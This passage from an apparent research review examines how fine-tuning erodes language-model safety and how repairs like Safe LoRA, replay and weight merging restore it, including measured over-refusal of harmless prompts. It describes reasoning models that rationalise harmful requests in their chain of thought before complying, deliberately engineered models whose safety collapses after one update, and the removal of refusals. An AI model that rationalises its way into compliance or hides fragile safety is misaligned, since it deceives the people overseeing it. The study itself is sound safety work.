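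Reasoning training is a better test than film reviews, but it still only roughly approximates a jump in general capability. The s1.1 models learned from only about 1,000 worked solutions, which are unlikely to have taught them graduate-level science. The training probably brought out abilities that Qwen already had. The original chat model's safety training had covered roughly the same range of knowledge. A system that acquired new abilities might encounter dangers unlike any in its safety training.

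The repairs also rely on conditions that might not hold for such a system. Lee and colleagues assume that the model still recognises harmful requests and that a classifier can recognise safe answers. Sun and colleagues have some evidence that the judge can be weak. With Qwen2.5-7B as the grader instead of GPT-4o, the 7-billion-parameter R1 model's average safety score rose from 52.6% to 97.5%, well above the grader's own 72.5%. But judging whether another model has refused a request is easier than resisting a clever request, and the grader worked from written guidance for each prompt. We can learn little from this result about judging work that the grader can't follow.

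The evidence is mixed for the claim, which Soares defends, that capabilities outrun alignment. After training on mathematics problems, LIMO gained nine points on graduate-level science, while its harmful score nearly doubled. The new capability spread to another subject, but the old refusals did not fully carry over to the new way of answering. Harmful training data don't seem necessary for this. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the same problem with 10,000 reasoning examples, of which a keyword search flagged only 146, nearly all science problems that mention the poison ricin. But the training method matters, because Cho and colleagues found much less damage when models learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

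Yet refusal also spreads very easily once a model is trained to refuse again. Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to raise s1.1-7B's share of safe answers from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. After 1,000 examples of DirectRefusal, refusal seems to have spread even to algebra problems. Refusal, at least, generalises no less readily than reasoning, and the difficulty is limiting it to harmful requests.

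I think this counts against the idea that every gain in capability must reduce safety. It fits a weaker claim, that safety falls behind by default until someone notices and repairs it. In all these experiments, researchers could notice the loss because harmful answers are easy to spot and refusals are easy to grade. A change in a system's goals might not show up in its harmful answers or its refusals.

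## Whether the repaired model keeps its skill and usefulness

A repaired model is evidence against a conflict between skill and safety only if it still has the skill. Studies of repair usually compare the repaired model's task score with the fine-tuned model's and treat the skill as kept if the two scores are close. That comparison leaves out how well the model did the task before fine-tuning.

### Measuring what survives the repair

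Retention is the share of the gain from fine-tuning that survives the repair:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{repaired}} - s_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{fine-tuned}} - s_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score on the task that fine-tuning was meant to teach. Retention is 100% if the repair keeps the whole gain and 0% if it returns the model to its original score. Retention can fall outside that range.

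Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 87.5% to 90%, and a repair lowers it to 87.5% again. The repaired model keeps 97% of the fine-tuned model's score but none of the gain from fine-tuning. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) uses both measures, which can differ widely. In its tests, one pruning method kept 78% of the fine-tuned models' scores on the task itself. On other benchmarks that fine-tuning had also improved, the method kept −6% of the gain, meaning that scores ended slightly below where they were before fine-tuning.

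Tests of general knowledge can also hide a loss, because they mostly measure what the model knew before fine-tuning. In *SafeAnchor*, Llama-2-7B-Chat learned medicine, law and programming in turn. Its average score in those fields rose from 38.2 to 62.7 with ordinary LoRA but only to 57.8 with Safe LoRA, which therefore kept 80% of the gain. The MMLU scores were 44.8 and 44.9, so anyone who checked only MMLU would have missed the difference. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Alpaca but checked the repaired versions on MMLU, BoolQ and easy science questions.

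An average over many benchmarks can hide damage to a single ability. When Abro and Tahir trained Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. Across 14 fine-tuned models and nine other benchmarks, they found 55 improvements of at least three points and 30 losses of that size, so gains on some benchmarks could offset a large loss on another in a model's average.

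### Safe LoRA on tasks with checkable answers

Vishnubhotla and colleagues re-tested Safe LoRA, which edits the fine-tuning update after training, and published all the scores needed to calculate retention. They used two Llama and two Qwen models and four tasks with verifiable answers: GSM8K, ARC, BoolQ and Science10k, a set of science questions with worked answers. For each model and task, they tried four LoRA settings and saved the model after each of five epochs, giving 20 versions to choose from. They measured harmfulness on 1,840 unsafe prompts, as the share of answers that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, labelled unsafe.

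The table compares the most accurate LoRA version with the most accurate Safe LoRA version. The last column gives the harmfulness of the original model, the LoRA version and the Safe LoRA version.

| Model and task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Retention | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, GSM8K | 9.70% | 35.78% | 32.68% | 88% | 9.39% → 11.23% → 7.23% |
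| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.94% | 68.46% | 67.78% | 97% | 5.11% → 6.93% → 3.18% |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.70% | 72.78% | 79.08% | 142% | 27.01% → 8.46% → 6.94% |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 44.43% | 76.80% | 81.58% | 115% | 6.80% → 7.03% → 5.86% |
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 26.13% | 55.40% | 47.40% | 73% | 9.39% → 10.76% → 8.27% |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.07% | 74.07% | 69.93% | 84% | 5.11% → 3.62% → 6.72% |
| Qwen-4B, Science10k | 29.47% | 75.27% | 76.80% | 103% | 27.01% → 14.15% → 8.31% |
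| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.73% | 77.73% | 75.93% | 97% | 6.80% → 5.71% → 9.74% |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that LoRA raised Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 22.52 points. The most accurate Safe LoRA version kept 21.84 of those points (97%) and more than halved the harmful answers. The safest version kept only 3.79 points (17%), leaving accuracy at 49.73%.

The safest version gave harmful answers 2.50% of the time, compared with 3.18% for the most accurate one, a difference of about a dozen answers out of 1,840. But it solved about 240 fewer of the 1,319 test problems, so a developer who chose a version by its safety score alone would have lost most of the skill for very little extra safety. The two versions may come from different epochs or LoRA settings, so the safest one may have learned less mathematics before Safe LoRA edited it.

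Safe LoRA did worse on Science10k. Even the most accurate Safe LoRA versions of both Llama models lost a noticeable part of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning, and the most accurate versions of both 8-billion-parameter models were less safe than plain LoRA. With Qwen-8B, even the safest Safe LoRA version gave more harmful answers than plain LoRA (6.57% against 5.71%) and kept only 82% of the gain. Fine-tuning had made both 8-billion-parameter models slightly safer than before, so Safe LoRA had no overall loss of safety to repair and may have removed some of the changes that made them safer.

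In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the most accurate Safe LoRA version kept at least 88% of the gain. The exceptions were the two Llama models on Science10k. But in five combinations the most accurate version was less safe than plain LoRA, though in one of them the difference was only 0.03 points.

Some of the skill these scores measure is probably just the ability to write answers in the expected format, so a retention of 97% partly shows that the repaired model can still do that. The scoring program searches for the final answer in a fixed pattern, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format may have lowered some scores. Llama-8B solved 45.94% of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, whereas Djuhera and colleagues measured 73.8% for the Llama-3.1 model of that size. Llama-1B's original score on ARC was 19.28%, below the roughly 25% expected from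 guessing.

Retention is also an unreliable measure when the gain is small. On BoolQ, the safest Safe LoRA version of Qwen-4B kept 28% of the gain, but that gain was only 2.87 points, or 46 questions.

### Incoherent answers that look unsafe

Qwen-4B on ARC seems to be one of Safe LoRA's best results. LoRA fine-tuning raised harmfulness from 27.0% to 48.7%, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 5.75% while keeping 88% of the accuracy gain. But fine-tuning on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model often answered safety prompts the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these one-letter answers unsafe.

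Training on BoolQ, where every answer is "True" or "False", had a similar effect. When a user claimed to have murdered a friend and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence, the fine-tuned Llama-8B answered "FALSE", which Llama Guard labelled unsafe. That answer doesn't help anyone destroy evidence, so in cases like this the label reflects a loss of ability, not a loss of safety. Safe LoRA made the answers more coherent, so some of the apparent improvement in safety on these tasks comes from the model writing sentences again. One-word answers could still be harmful, such as "True" in reply to a question about whether some group of people is inferior.

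Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that such exchanges are too unlike the judge's training data. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that safety classifiers are often overconfident and that their accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed harm and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, ranged from 60.0 on Llama 2's answers to 91.2 on Starling's. Fine-tuning and repair both change how a model writes, so the judge's accuracy could differ between answers written before and after either one.

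Researchers also disagree about how to count broken answers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to treat incoherent or nonsensical answers as safe. This keeps the judge from flagging single letters as harmful, but a repair that left the model producing only nonsense would get a perfect safety score. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses one label for gibberish and another for gibberish with harmful content, which seems better. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers as well. In their Qwen-4B models, harmfulness scores tended to rise as the answers became less coherent.

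### Safety that returns with more training

In these experiments, safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then recovered while accuracy kept rising. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they were originally, and Qwen-4B was safer. Only Llama-1B was less safe on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers, but the recovery means that researchers who stop fine-tuning early may be repairing damage that further training on the same task would have reduced.

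Fraser and colleagues had found no such recovery. Harmfulness in their models rose or stayed high over five epochs of training on Alpaca or Dolly. Their batches were four times as large as the later study's, so five epochs came to about 1,100 updates, whereas the later study made roughly 800 per epoch on Alpaca. Their updates were also smaller, because their learning rate was a tenth as high. Their models may not have trained long enough to recover.

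The choice of test also affects the result. Fraser and colleagues measured whether the model complied with a request, while the later study mainly measured whether the answer was harmful. When Llama-1B was trained on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs but compliance rose. After five epochs on GSM8K, Llama-8B was clearly safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence against a trade-off than it appears from the averages.

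### Training on refusals or matching the original model

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their figures don't show whether the safer models also refused more harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured over-refusal as well as attack success rate and task scores, but they tested prevention rather than repair. They trained in stages on code, German summaries and science questions, adding the same 500 prompts to each stage's 5,000 task examples. Of those prompts, 350 were harmful and 150 were harmless but resembled the harmful ones.

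The total loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{scores}}$$

$L_{\text{answers}}$ trains the model to give the supplied answer to each added prompt, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful. $L_{\text{scores}}$ is the squared difference between the model's scores for possible next tokens and the original model's scores. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the method is ordinary replay. With $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, it only trains the model to match the original's scores, like the DER method that Alssum and colleagues tested. Setting both to 1 combines the two.

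The table gives averages over three orders of the tasks. OR-Bench-hard is the difficult part of OR-Bench.

| Model | Method | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Task training only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
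| Mistral-7B | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Task training only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

The task scores don't reflect these differences. Mistral's code score, which measures similarity to the correct text, rose from 9.8 before training to 54.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. With replay it was 53.2, or 98% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning, yet the replay model refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless prompts.

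On Mistral, replay cut ASR by 51.1 points but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 53.4 points. Matching changed ASR by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. The original Mistral answered more than half of the harmful requests, so replay, which brought ASR down to 1.0%, made the model much safer than it was originally. Matching was enough to preserve the original level of safety, so most of the over-refusal that replay added accompanied safety that Mistral had never had.

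Llama was already safe, so the extra over-refusal from replay is easier to see. Matching kept ASR slightly below the original level and left over-refusal on XSTest at 4.5%. Replay lowered ASR by a further 3.7 points but raised over-refusal on XSTest to 24.9%. A test of Gemma-2-9B with a single task order showed a similar difference on OR-Bench-hard, where over-refusal was 79.0% originally, 82.4% with matching and 91.6% with replay.

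The experiment also provides evidence about why safety was lost. With no added prompts, Llama learned the same three tasks in six different orders, and its final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. ASR was 10.4% after the science questions when they came first, but the final ASR averaged 47.7% when they came last. All six models had trained on the same data for the same number of epochs, and their scores on the earlier tasks fell by only a couple of points on average. The loss of safety therefore depends on the order of training as well as on the skills the model acquires, which is hard to explain if those skills themselves conflict with safety.

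### Why replay makes a model refuse too much

Replay trains the model on a fixed answer to each prompt, regardless of how it would have answered. The 350 refusals came from a public dataset, although Ruellan and Benavides-Prado chose harmful prompts that the original models already refused. Matching instead preserves the original model's tendencies, including how likely it was to help.

Replay also seems to have changed how Llama refuses. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the direction in Llama's internal states most associated with refusal, the original model lost 69% of its refusals, the matching model 71%, and the replay model only 6%. The replay model may have learned a second, less discriminating way to refuse, but they caution that they examined only one direction in one layer and could have missed a similar mechanism elsewhere. On Mistral, the difference between the methods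 was much smaller.

The balance of harmful and harmless prompts in the added data also matters. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used an even split on Mistral with the combined method, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard dropped from 58.8% to 48.0% in one task order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. The attack success rate rose, but by fewer percentage points, from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%.

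A repair that uses no refusal examples can even reduce over-refusal. Abro and Tahir split the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into separate directions and delete the weak ones, which they regard as noise left over from training. For a square matrix, they delete directions weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength. After fine-tuning on WikiQA, a question-answering task, Qwen3.5-4B refused 15.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2.8%. The repair lowered this to 4.0%, and the model still refused 97% of harmful requests.

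The same method restored most of the refusals that Llama-3.2-3B had lost after training on Winogrande, a test of common sense. The share of harmful requests the model refused had fallen from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84.0%. Across 14 models, the repaired versions' task scores averaged 97% of the fine-tuned versions' scores, but this raw ratio doesn't show how much of the gain from fine-tuning survived. It is also unclear whether the method works because it removes "noise", since averaging the original and fine-tuned weights reversed 76% of the damage to other abilities, compared with 81% for the new method.

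### Safe LoRA and over-refusal

When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to their fine-tuned Llama models, the attack success rate roughly halved but over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose about fourfold, which they call a trade-off.

Another explanation is that Safe LoRA partly undid the effects of fine-tuning. Task training had raised Llama's ASR by 32.5 points, and Safe LoRA removed 18.0 of them, or 55%. The same training had lowered over-refusal by 61.3 points, and Safe LoRA restored 32.6 of them, or 53%. Whether the repaired model counts as less helpful depends on which model it is compared with. It refused many more harmless questions than the fine-tuned model, but fewer than the model Meta released.

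For Mistral, the result depended heavily on the threshold for choosing which updates to edit. The researchers didn't tune the threshold for each model or measure task scores after the edit, so these results can't show whether a better setting would have restored safety and kept the skill.

### Which costs are necessary

Poor settings explain the largest loss of skill, in which Llama-8B lost 83% of its gain on GSM8K. Another version of the model kept nearly the whole gain and was almost as safe. Kim and colleagues similarly attribute the original loss of safety largely to poor training choices. The cause of the loss on Science10k is less certain. No Safe LoRA version of either Llama model kept the full gain, but that could be a limit of Safe LoRA rather than of the models.

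Replay causes over-refusal mostly because its training signal is crude, since matching the original model's outputs preserved safety with much less over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues found that learning without forgetting (LwF) caused even less. LwF uses no safety examples and keeps the model's internal states on task prompts close to their original values. After LwF training on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.7% and refused only 3.0% of harmless prompts. These results need checking, because LwF's ASR figures for 10% harmful data are almost identical to its figures for clean data on all three tasks, yet its ASR jumps to 55.6% with 20% harmful data. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was also lower with LwF, at 36.6% compared with 49.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

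The best candidate for a real trade-off is on OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. The methods that kept Llama-3-8B's average ASR below 6% left it refusing more than 70% of these prompts on average. One run with the combined method did a little better, refusing 66.6% with an ASR of 0.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning and Safe LoRA led to far fewer refusals but left the models much less safe. A model that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart has to either refuse some harmless ones or answer some harmful ones, but a model with better judgment could make fewer of both mistakes. The trade-off doesn't involve the new skills, because Llama wrote code and answered science questions about equally well whether it refused 11% of these prompts or 77%.

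## Whether the restored safety holds up

A repaired model can refuse nearly every harmful request on a standard test and still be less safe than the original model. Most of these test requests are short, blunt and in English, and so are most of the safety examples that researchers use for repair. A low attack success rate (ASR) may therefore mean only that the model has learned to refuse requests that look like the repair data. Guo and colleagues describe refusal as partly a shallow, output-level mechanism, which would make this narrow behavior easy to teach.

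Even two tests of plain requests can give very different results. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) introduce SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing safety loss, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. One Llama model that they fine-tuned on medical data refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a common test set, but only 22.1% of those in another, AdvBench. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since they scored HarmBench with a trained classifier and AdvBench by searching the responses for stock refusal openings.

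The repaired model's score on any test is hard to interpret without the original aligned model's score. If the original also complied with a disguised request, the repair didn't cause that failure.

### Old refusals or new ones

A repair that brings back the original refusals should work for everything they used to cover, while one that teaches new refusals may work only for what is in the repair data.

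Abro and Tahir provide good evidence that old refusals can return. They tuned their repair on capability tests alone, yet it restored most of one Llama model's lost refusals. The repair included no safety examples, so the ability to refuse must have survived fine-tuning. Bach compared the losses of the original and repaired versions of a Qwen model on each text in a harmful set. By the third repair step, the two sets of losses had a correlation of 0.996. However, Bach describes the original ranking of the texts as preserved, so some of the agreement may have survived fine-tuning rather than returned with the repair.

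Other repairs clearly add something new. In one SafeTune experiment, training a Llama model away from harmful answers raised its average refusal rate over seven tests from 13.6% to 99.1%, compared with 78.1% for the original model.

### A clinical assistant with half its refusals back

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model became a helpful medical assistant but also began to answer requests such as how to make illegal drugs. They then tried three repairs that edit the weights directly, using a reference model with extra safety training. Task arithmetic adds a fraction of the weight change from that safety training to the fine-tuned model. RESTA is similar, and SafeMerge is the layer-by-layer merging that Djuhera and colleagues proposed.

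| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge took 4.3 seconds and recovered about half of the loss on HarmBench (14.5 of 29.5 points) and 72% of the loss on AdvBench. Task arithmetic reached the same HarmBench score but recovered only 34% of the AdvBench loss, so a developer who looked only at HarmBench couldn't have told the two repairs apart.

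Recovery was also uneven across 18 probe requests. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, the fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, while the repaired model refused directly. The fine-tuned model's answer was incoherent but not dangerous, so part of the measured loss of safety may be a loss of coherence.

Clinical accuracy hardly changed after the repair, but this doesn't show that the model kept its new skill. Fine-tuning had slightly lowered the MedMCQA score, so there was no gain in accuracy to lose. Fine-tuning had taught the model how to conduct a consultation, which exam questions don't test.

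The missing half of the refusals isn't clear evidence of a conflict either. At full strength, task arithmetic cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and MedMCQA accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. An edit that damages both refusals and medical knowledge this badly is too crude to show what a better repair could recover.

### Kinds of harm outside the repair data

A repaired model passes this check if it refuses kinds of harmful request missing from the repair data about as often as the original model did. That would suggest the repair brought a general ability to recognise harm back into use, which fits both generic disruption and the view that the model still recognised harm but had stopped refusing in response. Failures scattered across topics would suggest the repair taught the model a list of topics to refuse. Failures concentrated in the field of the new skill would be stronger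 evidence about the cause, because the conflict explanation predicts them there.

The second SafeTune case, a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions, partly fits that last pattern. Seth and colleagues repaired its weights and then added steering, which adjusts the model's internal states as it runs. They tested the assistant on general harmful requests and on requests that invite unfair lending. They also counted answers that used a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision.

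| Stage | General refusals | Unfair-lending refusals | Answers citing a protected attribute | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Repaired and steered | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The repaired model refused general requests more often than the original did, but on lending requests even the steered version cited protected attributes more often than the original. Testing only general requests would therefore have made the model look fully repaired. Much of the weakness on lending was already present in the original, which refused only 8.3% of those requests. The lending sample also seems to be tiny, since all the percentages fit a set of 24 prompts. That would mean the first repair recovered only one refusal.

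Decision quality rose at each stage of the repair while biased answers became less common. The conflict explanation correctly predicts where the failure occurs, but if discriminatory reasons had helped the model do its task well, as that explanation implies, removing some of them should have made its decisions worse.

Results on unseen English requests are better, though they come from preventing the loss of safety during fine-tuning rather than restoring it afterwards. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested models after three rounds of fine-tuning with their combination of replay and matching. On three further test sets, Mistral answered between 0.7% and 8.3% of harmful requests, compared with 35.8% to 43.1% for the original model. Llama answered far fewer than its original on HarmBench (1.1% against 5.8%) but slightly more on the harmful part of OR-Bench (4.7% against 4.1%). The prompts were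 new, but many of the kinds of harm were probably familiar.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found signs that repair can replace a model's original refusals with new ones. They used several training methods to break and then repair Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and tested the results on 1,900 harmful questions in ten categories. The broken models failed in different categories, but the repaired models had similar patterns of failure, which seemed to depend mainly on the repair dataset. If each model had recovered its old refusals, its original pattern should have returned. But the researchers broke the models with harmful data, which may have damaged the old refusals more than harmless data would.

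### Reworded requests and longer conversations

A model that refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version has probably learned to react to the wording. If the restored model refuses both, that would suggest its refusals again depend on its judgement of harm. If it answers the disguised version, that would mostly be evidence about the repair rather than about why safety was lost, unless the failures are concentrated on requests that resemble the new task.

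In Lyu and colleagues' mixed training on school mathematics, the failures did relate to the new task, since the models still answered more harmful requests styled as mathematics problems than the original model had. But those requests shared only the format of the task, and it is hard to see why the skill of solving equations should require complying with harmful requests written in that format.

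Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied a different weakness in reasoning models. After harmless training in mathematics, science or code, these models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the requests in one test, while the original models did so for less than 5%. In many cases the model wrote in its chain of thought that the request was harmful, then made up an innocent reason for it, for example that the user might be a security professional. When asked directly, the same models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

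To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach stopped the model after an excuse and regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse. The excuses raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered a measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed each measure by 0.2 or less.

This result looks more like a conflict between safety and the skill being trained than most of the evidence from harmless training does, because reasoning training plausibly teaches a model to consider several readings of a question. But when Yong and Bach mixed 50 safety examples into the training, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests with no loss on tests of mathematics and science, so any conflict was easy to avoid.

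The restored safety was weaker than the refusal rate suggests. In about 37% of the safe answers, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying before the model refused. The model also resisted simple rewordings better than the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. Original chat models often comply with disguised requests too, so a comparison with the original Qwen model is needed to tell how much of this weakness is new.

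No study seems to have tested repaired models in multi-turn conversations, where the harmful purpose may emerge gradually. Both Seth and colleagues and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado leave this to future work, along with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect the model. If a repaired model complied with a harmful request late in a conversation where the original model still refused, that would support the view that the repair restored only the opening words of a refusal.

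### Other languages and agentic tasks

There also seems to be no evidence on how repaired models behave in languages other than the one used for the repair. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their models on German summaries but tested safety in English, and Yong and Bach also worked mainly in English. If an English repair restored refusals in Korean, fine-tuning had probably damaged a step the model uses for both languages. If it restored only the English refusals, the repair was narrow, but the cause of the original loss would still be unknown.

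Another gap is agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a command line. These would be a particularly useful test of the conflict explanation, because a good agent keeps working until it finishes, but safety sometimes requires it to stop halfway. If careful repairs with agentic safety examples kept failing, or succeeded only by making the agent abandon legitimate work, that would be better evidence of a conflict than any result from school mathematics.

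### Another round of harmless fine-tuning

A small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals, whether they are original or restored. A fair test of durability would therefore give the original and the repaired model the same harmless fine-tuning. If both lost safety at the same rate, refusals in general would be fragile, not just restored ones. If the repaired model lost it faster, the repair would be weaker than the original safety training.

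A relapse alone would not show that the old and new tasks conflict. In the two-weight example based on Evron and colleagues' work, retraining on the old task alone moved the weights to $(1, -0.5)$. Another round on the new task moves them to $(0.75, -0.75)$, which loses a quarter of the old task. The tasks don't conflict, because $(1, -1)$ solves both, and a repair that had reached that point would not have relapsed.

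The example suggests that retraining the repaired model on the same task data would be a more informative version of the test. If the model has both the skill and the refusals, it has little left to learn from those data, so its weights should barely change. If it quickly started complying with harmful requests again, that would suggest the repair had removed something that helps the model fit the task data, even if the skill tests had not detected the loss.

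No study seems to have run either version on a model that lost its safety through harmless fine-tuning and was then repaired. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA after each of three rounds of training, but they trained every round on the unrepaired model, so they didn't test whether a repair survives further training. The one-example repair worked even when Zhang and colleagues had poisoned the fine-tuning data against it, but this doesn't show that the repair would last.

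The closest evidence comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers took a Llama 3 model whose refusals had been deliberately removed and made it safe again, using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, as the only safety signal. The resulting model could respond oddly, as when it answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, but it withstood adversarial prompts better than models trained on preferences between answers.

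Fine-tuning on harmless data then removed this new safety. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, two of the trained models rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and from 0.08 to 0.91, while the original Llama model stayed at 0.12. So safety that looks as good as the original when tested with clever prompts can be far less durable under further training. But the removal and the repair were both unusual, so safety restored with ordinary examples might last longer.

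Repeated training can weaken the original models' safety too. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, three rounds of training on code alone raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 points for Llama. When the combined method was used in every round, both models finished below their original ASR in all six task orders. Protecting a model during every round evidently works, at least on direct requests, but these results don't show that a single repair would last.

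Zhang, Li and colleagues put Llama-3.1 through five rounds of safety loss and repair. From round to round, the share of unsafe answers measured after repair tended to rise, the share measured after loss tended to fall, and general ability declined modestly. The harmful data directly contradict the repair data, so the experiment can't show whether training on a harmless skill would cause the same deterioration. If the skill and safety are compatible, the two-weight example predicts a smaller loss in each round.

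Durability also depends on how a model became safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models that learned to reflect on safety during pretraining and kept their attack success rate near zero after harmless fine-tuning. It also helped that the researchers mixed about 30 of the original training examples into the new data and changed the chat template at test time. *SafeGene* (2026) treats safety loss as a recurring problem and offers a reusable repair adapter that needs only light adjustment for each newly fine-tuned model.

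### Models that look the same until the next update

No amount of testing a model's answers can guarantee that the model will stay safe after further training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* by showing that two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still respond very differently to the same update.

Two networks can give identical outputs and still respond differently to the same training, even if each has only two weights. A network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ returns the input unchanged with weights $(1, 1)$ or $(10, 0.1)$, so no test of outputs can distinguish the two versions. Suppose both take one gradient descent step, with a learning rate of 0.01, on an example with input 1 where the loss rises by one unit for each unit of output. The gradient for each weight equals the other weight, so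 the first version moves to $(0.99, 0.99)$ and multiplies its input by about 0.98, while the second moves to $(9.999, 0)$ and outputs zero for every input.

For larger networks, Bakman and colleagues use the identity

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $A$ is any invertible matrix. Changing $A$ leaves every answer the same but changes the gradients. They show that someone can choose $A$ so that one update, even on harmless data, makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. With $h$ hidden units, a single update can release up to $h-1$ such answers, so larger networks can conceal more.

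They also deliberately trained language models to behave this way. Their fragile version of Llama-3.2-3B answered 95.4% of AdvBench requests safely at first, but only 8.5% after a single update on 32 Alpaca examples. The original model barely changed, going from 97.5% to 97.3%. The effect depended on the data, since an update on school mathematics left the fragile model at 92.3%. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues add that the failure persists through hundreds of update steps.

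The theorem shows only that such models can exist. It doesn't show that repair produces them, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training does. But it does mean that a repaired model and its original can have the same ASR on every test and still be at different distances from the edge of the "safety basin", the region where small weight changes leave safety intact. To check whether the distances differ, a developer has to examine the weights or fine-tune a copy and test it again.

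### Fragility and the cause of the loss

Restored safety that is easily lost again is evidence of a poor repair much more than evidence against generic disruption. If changes to the weights destroyed the original refusals, further changes should destroy the restored ones too, and sooner if the repair was shallow. A relapse would count against generic disruption only if it depended on which skill the model was learning. For example, refusals might disappear whenever a model improved at computer security, even with gentle training and a thorough repair, but survive equally large updates on other subjects. Nobody seems to have reported such a pattern.

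Some forms of fragility can still weaken the case for generic disruption. If a repaired model has both the skill and the refusals but loses its safety in another round of training, its earlier state is still evidence that the two are compatible. But if the repaired model only ever refused blunt requests in English, it never regained the original model's safety, and it proves only that the skill is compatible with a much smaller set of refusals. The clinical assistant is at best a partial proof, because it regained only about half of the HarmBench refusals it had lost.
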